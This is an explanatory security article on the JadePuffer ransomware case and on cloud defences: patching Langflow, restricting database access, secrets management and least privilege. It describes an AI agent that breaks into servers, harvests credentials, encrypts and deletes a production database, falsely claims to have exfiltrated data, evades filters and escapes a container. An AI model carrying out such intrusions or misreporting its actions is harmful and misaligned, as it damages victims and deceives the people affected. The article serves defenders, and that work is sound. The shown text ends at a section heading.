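# Defending cloud environments against AI-run attacks: lessons from the JadePuffer ransomware case

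## What happened in the JadePuffer attacks

JadePuffer is the name that Sysdig, a cloud security company, gave to the operator behind two ransomware intrusions in the summer of 2026. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files or databases, and the attackers demand money for the key. Until recently, people carried out such attacks themselves or wrote scripts to do it. JadePuffer left most of the work to an AI agent, a language model that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and chooses each next step without a person directing it. In the first intrusion, in late June, the agent broke into one server, collected passwords and keys, and then encrypted and deleted data on a second server, which ran a live production database. In the second, in July, the operator returned to the first server with new ransomware built to encrypt the files that hold trained AI models.

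The name JadePuffer covers both the person and the AI agent. Sysdig calls such an operator an "agentic threat actor", meaning an attacker who uses an AI agent to do the technical work. Michael Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*) that a human set up the operation, supplied the servers behind it and chose the victim. Headlines about ransomware without a human at the keyboard are therefore accurate about who typed the commands, but the AI system did not start the extortion by itself.

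### Where the information comes from

Nearly everything public about the case comes from two reports on Sysdig's website, Clark's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) on the first intrusion and Clark's *JADEPUFFER evolves* (2026) on the second. Other firms and bodies have written about it, but mostly at second hand. The security company WatchGuard acknowledges in *Ransomware*, its catalogue entry on JadePuffer, that most of what is known comes from Sysdig's research. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the case in its monitor of AI incidents, but its entry, *JADEPUFFER*, isn't independent confirmation because the text is AI-generated and based on press articles.

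Sysdig also sells runtime detection, software that watches what programs do as they run (which processes they start, which files they touch, which connections they open) and raises alerts on suspicious behaviour. Clark recommends runtime detection in the first report, and in the second points customers to the detection rules in Sysdig's own product. Sysdig gains when an attack looks new and when runtime detection would have caught it, which is a reason to read the word "first" with some care and to check each recommendation against the events. The captured code and timestamps that Clark published are detailed and specific, and Sysdig's commercial interest is hardly a reason to doubt them.

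Outsiders have been a little more cautious about the attack's novelty. The notes to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's episode *JADEPUFFER* (2026), which featured Clark as a guest, call the case "one of the first" of its kind. Scholes (2026), of the security firm Expel, reported in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* that a colleague, Aaron Walton, thought a person still directed the model and the attack looked distinctly unskilled. By late November, McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, were reporting explosive growth in successful attacks by AI agents, and Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, had tracked further campaigns.

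### The systems involved

A cloud server is a computer that a company rents from a provider such as Amazon or Google and manages over the internet. It is usually a simulated computer, one of many running on a large machine in a data centre. The company's network settings determine whether strangers can also reach it. In the first intrusion, both key servers were open to the internet.

Companies often run each application on such a server inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a limited view of the machine. Many containers can share one machine, called the host. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, takes instructions through a special file on the host called the Docker socket. Any program that can write to this socket can tell Docker to start a new container with the host's entire disk attached and no restrictions. According to Clark, access to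 the socket is equivalent to having root, the unrestricted administrator account, on the host. Some companies still make the socket available inside an application's container. An attacker who takes over that application can then get out of the container and onto the host, which is known as container escape.

Langflow is a free, open-source tool for building applications on top of language models. Langflow servers are attractive to attackers because they tend to hold credentials for the many other services these applications use. The credentials include API keys, which are the passwords that programs use to reach a paid service such as OpenAI's, and logins for cloud accounts and databases. Clark adds that teams often set these servers up quickly and without controls on who can connect.

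The other two programs, MySQL and Nacos, ran on the second server. MySQL is a common database program that stores data in tables for other software to use. Nacos, which is widely used in systems built on the Chinese company Alibaba's technology, stores other programs' settings and the addresses they use to reach one another. A business that has split its software into dozens of small services may depend on Nacos for all of them to work together. Nacos kept its data in the MySQL database, so anyone with full control of the database could change or erase that data.

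### The first intrusion

The agent entered through a remote code execution flaw in Langflow that let anyone on the internet run code on the server without logging in. It then worked by sending the server small programs, or payloads, and reading what came back. Clark counted more than 600 distinct payloads, which are the main record of the operation.

The agent first identified what kind of machine it was on and what was running there. It then searched simultaneously for API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini, cryptocurrency wallets, database passwords, and cloud credentials, including those for the Chinese providers Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei as well as the large American ones. It also copied Langflow's own database, including stored credentials and user records, to temporary files, went through them, and then deleted the files.

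Next the agent scanned the internal network for other services that the Langflow server could reach and tried default usernames and passwords on them. These worked on at least one service, MinIO, a program for storing large files. The agent listed everything in the store, which included application data, backups and machine-learning files, and then fetched by name a credentials file containing what looked like a working pair of access keys. To keep its access to the Langflow server, it added a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes, a signal known as a beacon.

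All this took place on or around the first machine the agent entered. The real target was a separate server, also exposed to the internet, running MySQL and Nacos. Moving from the first compromised machine or account to others is called lateral movement, and attackers usually do it using something they found along the way. In this case, the agent logged in to MySQL as root with the correct password, but Clark did not see it obtain that password. CyberScoop infers that a person had it from an earlier compromise, while Clark writes in his own report only that its origin is unknown. So the case doesn't show that secrets from the Langflow server opened the database, although a quick reading of the sequence suggests they did.

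Once it had access to the database, the agent attacked Nacos in several ways. It tried a login bypass that had been public since 2021. It tried to forge a login token with Nacos's default signing key, but gave up when the response indicated that a custom key was in use. (Clark elsewhere lists an unchanged default key among the weaknesses the attack relied on, which is hard to reconcile with this.) It used its control of the database to add its own administrator account directly to Nacos's tables. The first login with that account failed. Thirty-one seconds later the agent sent a corrected version that worked, which became Sysdig's best-known evidence that a model, not a person, was running the attack. The agent also spent about eight minutes testing whether it could break out of the database onto the underlying machine, but Clark describes no successful attempt.

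The agent then encrypted all 1,342 configuration items in Nacos and deleted the originals and their history. It left a ransom note in a new database table, with a demand, a Bitcoin address and an email address. Two minutes later it replaced the note with one that gave the exact number of encrypted items. The encryption key was random, and the payload displayed it once without saving it or sending it anywhere, so Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying.

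The agent then deleted whole databases. It described them as high-value targets in its code comments and wrote that it had already copied the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy. When one deletion failed because of links between tables in different databases, the agent switched off the check that protects those links, deleted the database, and switched the check back on.

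Sysdig observed all of this from the Langflow server, through which the agent sent its payloads to the database. Clark worked from what he captured there, so he had a good record of the agent's commands but a much poorer one of what the victim had left. For example, he does not report whether the victim had backups.

### The second intrusion

Within weeks of the first attack, the operator returned to the same Langflow server through the same flaw. The agent again searched for credentials and tried them on internal services, but this time it found a Docker socket and began using it. It tried to download new ransomware, which Sysdig calls ENCFORGE, but the download failed. Over the next five and a half minutes or so, the agent wrote and corrected a series of scripts for escaping from the container. The last script was meant to copy the ransomware onto the host, start it, and count the encrypted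 files. ENCFORGE is a finished program, whereas the first attack used throwaway scripts. Its list of about 180 file types includes most of the formats used to store AI models and their training data. Clark estimates that rebuilding one such model costs $75,000 to $500,000. The ransomware carried the same contact address as the ransom note from the first attack, which Clark treats as the strongest evidence that the same operator was behind both.

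It is doubtful that this second attack encrypted anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (2026) reports that the operator encrypted the host's files, but Clark's evidence doesn't establish this. He prints the final script but none of its output. The script was written to copy the ransomware from a folder where the failed download had left nothing, and Clark describes no later download that worked. The download probably failed because the file's name on the attacker's server began with a dot, which the agent had left out of its request. The agent may well have escaped the container, as Clark says it did, but the published evidence doesn't rule out that it had no ransomware to run.

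### What Sysdig has not disclosed

Sysdig has not named the victim. Nor is it known which model powered the agent. CyberScoop reports that the researchers found signs of more than one, a detail absent from both of Clark's reports, and names none of them. (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini come up in the coverage because the agent was looking for keys to those services on the server it had broken into. It would be a mistake to read them as a list of the models behind the attack.)

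Clark states that Sysdig also cannot see the prompt or settings that the operator gave the agent. These matter more than the name of the model, because without them outsiders cannot tell how much the operator specified in advance. The operator may have ordered the deletion of the databases, or may have ordered only extortion, with the agent choosing deletion on its own. The origin of the Bitcoin address in the ransom note is also unclear. The address is a well-known example from Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data, but it is also a live wallet, and the operator may have supplied it.

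Sysdig also doesn't say what sort of machine the Langflow server was. Some of Clark's wording suggests it was a honeypot, a decoy server set up so that an attacker's use of it reveals the attack. He mentions a stolen file landing "inside the jail", and text that someone had "planted" for the agent to read. The server also remained open to the same flaw after Sysdig had published a report about it, which would be strange neglect on a real company's machine but normal on a honeypot. Clark never confirms this, but if the guess is right, the credentials, the file store and the Docker socket that the agent found there may all have been bait, and the second intrusion harmed no business. By contrast, Clark consistently describes the database server in the first intrusion as a victim's production system.

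The dates are also slightly unclear. The first report is dated July 1, and the second opens by giving the same date for it. A paragraph later, the second report reads, "Following the publication of our initial research on July 3, 2026, JADEPUFFER returned". July 3 could be a conflicting publication date or the day of the return. Press coverage doesn't settle it, though Paganini (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, was already writing about the research on July 3. Sysdig dated its detection rule for the new ransomware July 15, so the return most likely happened in the first half of the month. The start of the operation is even less clear. CyberScoop places the attack in late June, while Clark mentions in passing that he saw the agent respond to planted text in sessions weeks apart.

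### The stages and the defences against them

Many of these gaps make little practical difference to a defender. For *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*, Muncaster (2026) interviewed Heath Renfrow of the breach recovery firm Fenix24 about the first intrusion. Renfrow advised companies not to dwell on whether an attacker uses AI, because the stolen credentials and destroyed data are the same either way. He thinks defenders do have less time, though, if an agent can do in minutes what used to take a skilled person hours. The table below lists the stages of the two intrusions in order, with the defensive task that addresses each. Most of the measures are Clark's recommendations.

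| Stage of the attack | Intrusion | Defensive task |
|---|---|---|
| Entry through the exposed Langflow server | Both | Find servers that are open to the internet, update them, and close off functions that run code |
| Search for keys and passwords | Both | Keep credentials out of the server's environment and replace any that it may have exposed |
| Scan of internal services, with default or stolen passwords | Both | Set unique passwords, limit what each server can reach, and watch for one machine probing many others |
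| Scheduled beacon to the attacker's server | First | Restrict the outside addresses that a server may contact, and raise an alert on scheduled tasks that make outbound connections |
| Login to the separate MySQL server as root | First | Take administrator accounts off the internet and accept logins only from known addresses |
| New administrator account in Nacos, corrected within seconds | First | Prepare steps that cut off a compromised server or account within minutes |
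| Escape from the container through the Docker socket | Second | Remove the socket from application containers and raise an alert when an application creates a container |
| Claim to have copied the data elsewhere | First | Restrict outbound traffic, and keep records of it that can test such a claim |
| Encryption and deletion of data | First; attempted in the second | Keep backups that an attacker on the server cannot alter, of AI models as well as databases |

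## Finding and closing exposed servers

The two servers central to the first intrusion accepted connections from anywhere on the internet. Defenders therefore start by listing every service that anyone on the internet can reach, including AI tools that a team installed without telling others. They then find the services with known flaws or unchanged default settings, and take them off the internet, update them or restrict who can connect. Finally, they check from outside that the change worked.

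### The weaknesses in the first intrusion

The agent got in through a flaw in Langflow, CVE-2025-3248. Langflow users can write their own components in Python, and Langflow has a function that checks whether the code is valid. Before version 1.3.0, this check could run the code and didn't require a login, so a stranger could send the server a program and have it run. The flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, was published on April 7, 2025. On May 5, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to a catalogue of those that attackers are known to use, with a deadline of May 26 to apply the vendor's fix or, failing that, stop using the product. Attackers were by then using the flaw to install cryptocurrency miners, according to a Qualys researcher quoted in SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability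 list*.

The first intrusion came almost 14 months after CISA's listing and 13 months after the deadline. It shows that attackers still thought the flaw worth trying, but the delay doesn't prove that a company was negligent, because the Langflow server may have been a honeypot. Attempts have continued. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a web page that collects posts about the flaw, includes a September 2026 post by GreyNoise, a company that records internet scanning. GreyNoise had counted 3,968 connection attempts aimed at the flaw, in what it called "ordinary commodity crawling".

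The remaining weaknesses were on the production database server. One was CVE-2021-29441, a flaw in Nacos. Nacos servers exchange data with each other, and before version 1.4.1 an attacker could bypass the login check just by labeling a request as coming from another Nacos server. Updating Nacos fixes this flaw.

Another weakness was the default Nacos signing key. When a user logs in, Nacos issues a token, a piece of text that later requests carry in place of the password. Nacos signs the token with a secret key so that nobody else can make one, but it shipped with a default key. Clark writes that this key has been public since 2020 and that many deployments still use it. Anyone who knows the key can make a valid token for any user. Clark tells owners to replace it, upgrade to a release that requires a custom key, and keep Nacos off the internet.

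Somebody had apparently replaced the key on this server, but it made no difference, because the agent could add its own Nacos administrator through MySQL. So an owner can harden Nacos correctly and still lose it through the database underneath. (Clark also advises against letting Nacos itself connect to the database as root. That is sound, because it limits what someone who takes over Nacos can do to the other databases, but it would not have stopped an agent that had the root password from the start.)

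The open MySQL port was the most important weakness, and no patch can fix it because it wasn't caused by a software flaw. The server accepted connections from the internet and allowed the root account to log in over them. The agent had the correct password, so a stronger one would not have helped, although a recently changed one might have if the agent's copy came from an old leak. Clark recommends keeping administrator accounts off the internet and accepting connections on management ports only from known addresses. MySQL can enforce part of this itself, since every MySQL account specifies where its user may log in from. A firewall rule is the better first barrier because it also protects against flaws in MySQL. If the only program that needs the database runs on the same machine, as Nacos did here, MySQL doesn't need to accept outside connections at all.

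An address restriction might still have failed, because the agent reached the database from the Langflow server. If one company owned both machines and had put the Langflow server on the list of allowed addresses, the rule would have let the agent through. Sysdig has not said who owned each machine. The list should hold only the machines that need the database, and a tool for building AI applications rarely needs administrator access to a production database.

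### Listing what strangers can reach

A cloud provider's management console shows which of a company's servers have public addresses and which ports the firewall rules leave open. It won't show a server in an account that a team opened on its own, or one with a different provider. To get a full list, the company also needs to scan its addresses and domain names from outside and ask its staff about other servers.

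AI tools are the most likely to be missing from a company's inventory. *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026) lists Langflow, LMDeploy, marimo, LiteLLM and PraisonAI as tools that teams put on the internet quickly, without the protections that companies have spent years building around their databases. Morin, who works at Sysdig, recommends starting with an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of what AI infrastructure a company has and where. A small company could use a spreadsheet, if it covers experiments as well as official projects.

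Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, gives a more concrete method for finding and checking servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to call outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, for example to query a database or run code. Trent suggests first collecting the configuration files of AI applications such as Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code from staff computers, because these files record which MCP servers each application uses, their addresses and often their versions. The defender then looks on each machine for programs that are listening for connections, and asks each MCP server for its list of tools without supplying any credentials. If the server answers, it has no effective login. Anything found in this search that isn't on an approved list counts as unauthorised.

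Many of these programs listen on every network interface a machine has, when their owners needed them to accept connections only from the machine itself. This mistake may do no harm for years on a laptop behind a home router, but on a cloud server with a public address, anyone on the internet can reach the program as soon as the firewall allows it.

The inventory should record exact version numbers. Trent points out that a company can then identify the machines running a vulnerable version in minutes rather than the days it can otherwise take.

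It is hard to say how many exposed servers there are worldwide. Morin repeats an estimate of 175,000 internet-facing servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, but dates it only to "earlier this year" and gives no method. The news site Forkast reports that attackers targeted about 7,000 Langflow servers in a campaign starting on June 25, 2026. This is not a count of all Langflow servers on the internet or of break-ins. The campaign began at about the time of the first intrusion, but it used two newer flaws, and nothing published connects it to JadePuffer. Clark gives no figure for Nacos.

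VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on its Langflow decoys through three flaws, including CVE-2025-3248. Because decoys are set up to be broken into, this count measures how active the attackers are but not how many companies they have reached.

### Why Langflow 1.3.0 is no longer enough

A company that upgraded to Langflow 1.3.0 in 2025 and hasn't upgraded since is now vulnerable to newer attacks. After the second intrusion, in July 2026, The Hacker News advised upgrading to at least 1.9.1 because CISA had listed two more Langflow flaws. Version 1.9.1 is no longer enough either. The security firm Field Effect reported a flaw that Langflow fixed only in 1.10.1, and The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) describes two that affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8.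 CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) and The Stack cover two more that attackers have used. As of early December 2026, 1.13.0 is the lowest version that fixes all of the flaws below.

| First version with the fix | Flaw | What an attacker can do | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3.0 | CVE-2025-3248 | Run code without logging in | On CISA's list since May 5, 2025 |
| 1.7.1 | CVE-2026-33497 | Read files, including the key that signs login tokens, without logging in | CrowdSec saw 275 addresses try it in late August 2026 |
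| 1.9.0 | CVE-2026-33017 | Run code without logging in | On CISA's list since March 25, 2026 |
| 1.9.0 | CVE-2026-5027 | Write files to places of the attacker's choosing | The Stack reported attacks before CISA had listed it |
| 1.9.1 | CVE-2026-55255 | Get past the limits between one user and another | On CISA's list since July 7, 2026 |
| 1.10.1 | CVE-2026-9198 | Run code on the server | On CISA's list since August 4, 2026 |
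| 1.13.0 | CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186 | Get past the login; run code without an account | Not on CISA's list as of October 30, 2026 |

The table isn't complete. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), a government alert, warned in May of attacks through CVE-2025-34291, which Langflow had fixed the previous December. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported in September that attackers had begun using CVE-2026-0768, another flaw that lets strangers run code.

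The two newest flaws involve a default setting as well as a bug. Up to version 1.12.8, Langflow came with automatic login switched on. This setting gives any visitor superuser access, the most powerful kind, without a password, so measures that depend on a login do little to protect the server. According to a comment in Langflow's code, the setting is only for development. Version 1.13.0 switches it off by default, but owners should still confirm that it is off, since someone may have turned it on deliberately. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, does not say whether servers that already had automatic login off are safe from the two flaws, so owners should upgrade even if they have turned it off.

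Langflow released versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 on October 22, but only 1.13.0 has the fix. Owners who relied on automatic login have to prepare their existing account for a password before upgrading, or they may be locked out. The Hacker News advises backing up the database, secret key and uploaded files before upgrading. It also advises against reinstalling Langflow to regain access, because that can permanently delete the owner's work.

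An attacker who used CVE-2026-33497 to read the signing key can keep making valid login tokens even after an upgrade, much as anyone can on a Nacos server with the default key. CrowdSec therefore tells owners to upgrade and then replace the key.

Some of these flaws result from incomplete repairs. Trent writes that earlier fixes to automatic login made the tokens expire sooner but still let anyone obtain one. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on a separate group of Langflow flaws describes a login check that did not account for the default setting and treated strangers as the superuser, and calls it an incomplete fix of an earlier repair. One post that Intruder collected notes that CVE-2026-33017 reaches the same dangerous operation as CVE-2025-3248 through a different part of the program. Given this record, Langflow will probably have another such flaw before long, and owners whose servers can be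 reached only by staff will be much better protected when it does.

### When patching cannot be fast enough

Owners of newer tools often have far less than fourteen months to install an update. Morin reports that attackers now exploit flaws within hours of the first public advisory, in several cases before the flaw had a CVE number. The advisory often explains how the flaw works, and a language model can turn that explanation into a working attack. Morin's examples include CVE-2026-39987, a flaw in marimo, a notebook program for writing and running Python code. An AI agent used this flaw to enter a company's systems in May 2026.

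Attackers were using the Langflow flaw CVE-2026-33017 within 20 hours of its disclosure in March 2026, and CISA listed it on March 25. CrowdSec says version 1.9.0, which fixed the flaw, came out on April 14. If those dates are right, a company that installed every stable release on the day it appeared would still have been open to attack for about three weeks. The fix for CVE-2026-5027 was also slow. The security firm Tenable reported that flaw to Langflow's developers in January 2026. The Stack says the fix took six months, but CrowdSec's date for version 1.9.0 makes it closer to three.

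A CISA listing is a good reason to act at once, but a company can't safely wait for one. VulnCheck's table of exploited Langflow flaws dates CVE-2026-55255 to June 26, eleven days before CISA listed it, and includes others with no CISA date.

A company can cut off access to an exposed server in minutes by closing a port or removing the server's public address, and it can undo the change just as quickly if something important stops working. People who need the server from elsewhere can connect through a VPN, which admits only known users to the company's network, or from a short list of approved addresses. If neither is possible, the owner should switch the server off until a fix is available, as CISA's instruction for the original Langflow flaw implies. IBM offers no workaround for the flaws fixed in version 1.13.0, so a company that can't upgrade yet can only restrict access or switch the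 server off.

Filtering out malicious requests is a weaker stopgap. In the second intrusion, the agent built its first script one line at a time, so that no single request contained anything a filter would recognise, and it encoded the later scripts. A filter might stop a careless attacker, but it doesn't justify leaving a vulnerable server open.

Somebody also needs the authority to disconnect a server without a meeting, so a company can decide in advance who may disconnect which servers and who has to be told. For an AI tool that a dozen developers use, it is simpler never to give the server a public address. A security advisory published on a Friday evening can then usually wait until Monday, but the update is still needed because an attacker already inside the network can reach the server.

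The last step is to check the result from a machine outside the company's network, such as a rented server or a computer on a home connection. The MySQL and Nacos ports should be unreachable. A Langflow server that has to stay public should reject every request without a login, including requests to its MCP functions. The test has to cover every address that leads to the server, since a company may close one route and overlook a second public address that forwards traffic to the same place. Repeating the test on a schedule helps catch changes to firewall rules and ports that people opened for testing and forgot to close.

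If a server was exposed while attackers were exploiting one of its flaws, the owner should assume they may have broken in and should replace the credentials it held.

### Is it only basic hygiene?

Every measure so far is old advice, and some practitioners think this is the main lesson of the case. Scholes told Expel's readers that the fundamentals still matter. In ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Sally Vincent of the security firm Exabeam similarly says that the attack relied on older, known flaws and that patching them remains important, but acknowledges that AI makes exploiting them faster.

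Clark's report had already drawn a different conclusion from the same facts. It argues that neglected systems are in more danger than before because agents make "spraying the entire historical vulnerability catalogue effectively free". An owner whose unpatched server has gone five years without being compromised therefore can't assume it will be safe for a sixth.

Scholes and Vincent are right that the remedy is basic security hygiene and that the flaws were old. A closed port stops an AI agent just as it stops a person or a script, and closing one doesn't require a defence made specially for AI. Langflow had a fix for CVE-2025-3248 more than a year before the first intrusion, and Nacos owners had had since 2021 to deal with the login bypass. But patching alone would not have saved the database, because the agent logged in to MySQL with a valid password. Restricting who could connect to the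 database would have mattered more than any other hygiene measure.

Clark's claim is somewhat overstated. Trying a known flaw against thousands of servers took little effort long before agents could do it. Criminals were already using CVE-2025-3248 to install cryptocurrency miners in May 2025, and GreyNoise found it in routine scanning. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) describes ready-made attack modules for a free and widely used security-testing toolkit, which anyone can run without AI. JadePuffer also doesn't show an agent working through the whole catalogue of old flaws, since a person chose the victim.

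The agent cheaply did the work that comes after the first connection. On the Nacos server, it abandoned a closed route and repaired another that had failed. Fitting several old attacks to one unfamiliar server used to take a skilled person hours, so attackers had reason to save that time for valuable targets. This gave owners of small, odd or forgotten servers some protection without any effort on their part. If an agent can do the same work for the price of running a model, they lose much of that protection. Clark's warning seems right on this point.

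Two later cases also show that a flaw can become dangerous, or remain so, long after most people have stopped thinking about it. CVE-2024-37014, a Langflow flaw, entered VulnCheck's table of exploited flaws only in August 2026. In November, according to posts that Intruder collected, a VulnCheck decoy caught an attack through CVE-2025-3248 from an internet address that Microsoft had linked to an AI agent. Neither case proves that AI agents caused a general rise in attacks on old flaws, because VulnCheck's table doesn't show who used the 2024 flaw, and more than one attacker can use the same address.

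Calling this work "basic" also understates the effort involved. To install each fix in the table as it came out, an owner would have had to upgrade Langflow at least four times between April and October 2026, and a company may run dozens of tools. A small team that can't patch everything that often should first disconnect from the internet any servers that don't need to be there, then spend its patching time on the rest.

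## Limiting what stolen credentials can reach

Langflow has had repeated flaws, so it is sensible to plan for a break-in as well as try to prevent one. An attacker who takes over a server can use every password and key that its programs can read, so the damage depends on what those credentials give access to. A company can limit that damage in advance by keeping fewer credentials on the server and giving each one fewer permissions.

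### Why AI application servers hold so many secrets

A Langflow application, called a flow, is a chain of steps, such as searching a database, fetching a document and sending the results to a language model. Most services in the chain need a key or password, which the Langflow server has to supply. Morin compares such infrastructure to a warehouse of credentials.

Owners often pass keys to Langflow as environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts. Code running inside the program can read them all with one command. In the first intrusion, the agent searched for AI, cloud and database credentials, as well as configuration files and seed phrases, which are lists of words that anyone can use to rebuild a cryptocurrency wallet.

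The same key may also be stored in Langflow's database. According to Langflow's *Global variables*, the program copies environment variables it recognises, such as an OpenAI key, into that database when it starts. Owners can switch this off by setting `LANGFLOW_STORE_ENVIRONMENT_VARIABLES` to `False`. The agent also copied the database, so removing the keys from the environment alone would not have kept them from the agent.

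Langflow encrypts the stored keys, and Clark doesn't report whether the agent decrypted them. Encryption is weak protection here because Langflow needs ready access to the decryption key. An example configuration in Langflow's *Environment variables* sets this key as an environment variable, next to the administrator's password. EnterpriseDB, a database company that offers Langflow on its own platform, warns that a single key protects all users' stored credentials. Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* reported that attackers were reading this key, along with OpenAI and AWS keys, around the start of September 2026.

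IBM's *Weak Cryptographic Key Derivation Exposed All Stored Credentials* (2026) describes a Langflow flaw that made stored credentials trivial to decrypt for anyone who had obtained the secret key. Version 1.10.1 fixes the flaw, but no update can stop an attacker's code running inside Langflow from decrypting the credentials, because Langflow has to decrypt them to use them.

### How a default password opened the file store

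The MinIO step shows how one weak password can lead an attacker to more useful ones. The agent tried MinIO's two usual addresses, one on the internal network and one on the Langflow machine. It checked that the service was running, which needs no password, and then logged in with MinIO's default username and password, both `minioadmin`.

The agent could now list every bucket, MinIO's name for a top-level folder. The buckets held data, backups and state files from Terraform, a program that sets up servers and networks from written descriptions. State files record what Terraform has built and often contain passwords in plain text. The agent prioritized the state files and an internal configuration bucket when it listed the buckets' contents. It then fetched two files whose names suggested credentials, `.env` and `credentials.json`. The second file held the pair of access keys.

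Clark doesn't say what this pair opened or whether the agent used it. If the server was a honeypot, the pair may have opened nothing. But Clark reports that in the second intrusion, the agent tried to access internal databases and caches (stores of temporary data) with the credentials it had found.

A unique password would have stopped the agent at the MinIO login unless Langflow also held that password, which it would have if the flows used MinIO. In that case, the next barrier is the account's permissions. Limiting the account to the flows' own bucket would have kept the agent out of the configuration bucket and the backups. The table gives one change for each credential-related step of the first intrusion.

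| Step | Change that would have stopped it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Read AI and cloud keys from the environment | Keep the keys out of Langflow's environment | Copies in Langflow's database |
| Copy Langflow's database | None, since Langflow needs the database; keep only test credentials in it | User records |
| Log in to MinIO | Replace the default password | Any MinIO password that Langflow holds |
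| List backups and state files | Limit the account to one bucket | That bucket |
| Fetch the credentials file | Keep credential files out of the store | Secrets inside backups and state files |
| Log in to MySQL as root | Refuse root logins over the network | Ordinary database accounts |

### What a secrets manager can and cannot do

A secrets manager is a separate service that stores credentials and releases each one only to programs with permission to read it. Clark recommends moving secrets into one, away from processes that strangers can reach over the web. In *Agentic Ransomware Registers First Major Hit*, Shane Barney of Keeper Security, which sells such tools, also advises keeping credentials in a vault instead of in environment variables and replacing them automatically.

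Keeping keys in a secrets manager helps against an attacker who can read settings but can't run code. Before version 1.11.0, for example, anyone with a Langflow login could read the server's environment variables through a built-in component, according to IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling and sensitive configuration access*. They would have found fewer keys there if the keys had been stored in a manager.

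A secrets manager may not help at all against an attacker that can run code, as JadePuffer's agent could. Langflow has to fetch its keys without a person typing a password, so the server holds proof of its identity. The attacker's code can present the same proof, and the manager cannot tell the two requests apart. If the server has permission to read every secret the company owns, moving to a manager gives the attacker access to more than before, because the server used to hold only its own secrets.

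Attackers already try this. In March 2026, someone published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many AI providers. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2*, the malware collected environment variables and credential files, then tried to get access tokens from the cloud metadata service, which gives programs on a server temporary credentials for the cloud account. It also tried to read secrets stored in AWS Secrets Manager. In the marimo case of May 2026, an AI agent retrieved an SSH key from Secrets Manager.

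Langflow offers a partial alternative for companies that run it on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. It can keep users' credentials in Kubernetes' secret store instead of the Langflow database, so stealing the database alone no longer exposes them. But the setup in Langflow's instructions gives Langflow permission to read, change and delete secrets throughout its section of the cluster, so an attacker who takes over Langflow can still get the credentials.

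Permissions therefore matter more than the choice of product. A server should be able to read only the secrets it uses, and two applications with different needs shouldn't share an identity. EnterpriseDB advises keeping production credentials out of the tool for building flows, adding them only when a flow is deployed, and storing each flow's credentials separately. Langflow can also run a flow with credentials that the caller sends with each request. The server then doesn't need to store them, although an attacker already inside it could collect them as they arrive.

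### Narrow permissions and short lifetimes

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its job requires. *NATS-as-C2* (Clark, 2026) describes a good example from an attacker who broke into a Langflow server in May 2026 and, as far as anyone knows, was not JadePuffer. The attacker ran a network of machines for finding and testing stolen keys. Each machine could send in results but couldn't read the commands for the others, so capturing one gave no way into the rest.

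The owner of the AWS key that this attacker stole could have taken the same precaution. The attacker tried the key on eleven AWS services, including file storage, servers and hosted AI models. A key that could only read one folder would have failed on nearly all of them.

Database accounts also need narrow permissions. As root on the MySQL server, JadePuffer's agent read and wrote files on the machine, changed a server-wide setting and deleted whole databases. An ordinary application needs none of these powers, so its account should have access to only one database, and a separate account should handle changes to the table structure. These restrictions confine the damage to one database, but they can't protect the data in it, because if an application can edit its records, an attacker with its password can overwrite all of them.

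Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use them. In the May case, the attacker read the AWS key from Langflow's environment at 09:12, first used it at 09:21, and kept making calls with it until 13:39. A credential that expired after an hour would have stopped working by 10:12 at the latest. That would have prevented most of the afternoon's activity, but the attacker could still have used the credential for about 50 minutes. The attacker also returned to the Langflow server at 14:03 and could have taken a new credential then, so expiry works well only after the owner has cut off the attacker's access.

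### Stolen AI keys and spending caps

LLMjacking is Sysdig's term for running language models on someone else's account with stolen credentials. The thief can use the models directly or sell access to others, and Morin describes a black market that had reached an industrial scale by 2025. Morin cites estimates of up to $46,000 a day in charges to a victim in the worst case. Clark points out that an attacker can also run an AI agent on stolen access, so one victim pays for an attack on another. Sysdig has not reported that JadePuffer did this with the keys it was collecting.

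A spending cap at the AI provider limits the bill, and a separate key for each application lets the owner cancel one without stopping the others. However, a thief who uses up the day's allowance also shuts down the application that depends on it, so the cap should be somewhat above normal use, with a warning set well below the cap. Owners also need to check that the cap blocks further use, since some cloud budgets only send an alert.

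Caps on OpenAI or Anthropic keys don't stop attackers from reaching models through a cloud account. The attacker in May tried to use the stolen AWS key on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Any cloud key with permission to call models can be used this way, and most applications' keys don't need that permission. Attackers can also use models that a company runs itself, sometimes without stealing a key. Morin describes an attacker who used a victim's open Ollama server, which required no login, to power an automated attack tool.

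### An illustrative example with five credentials

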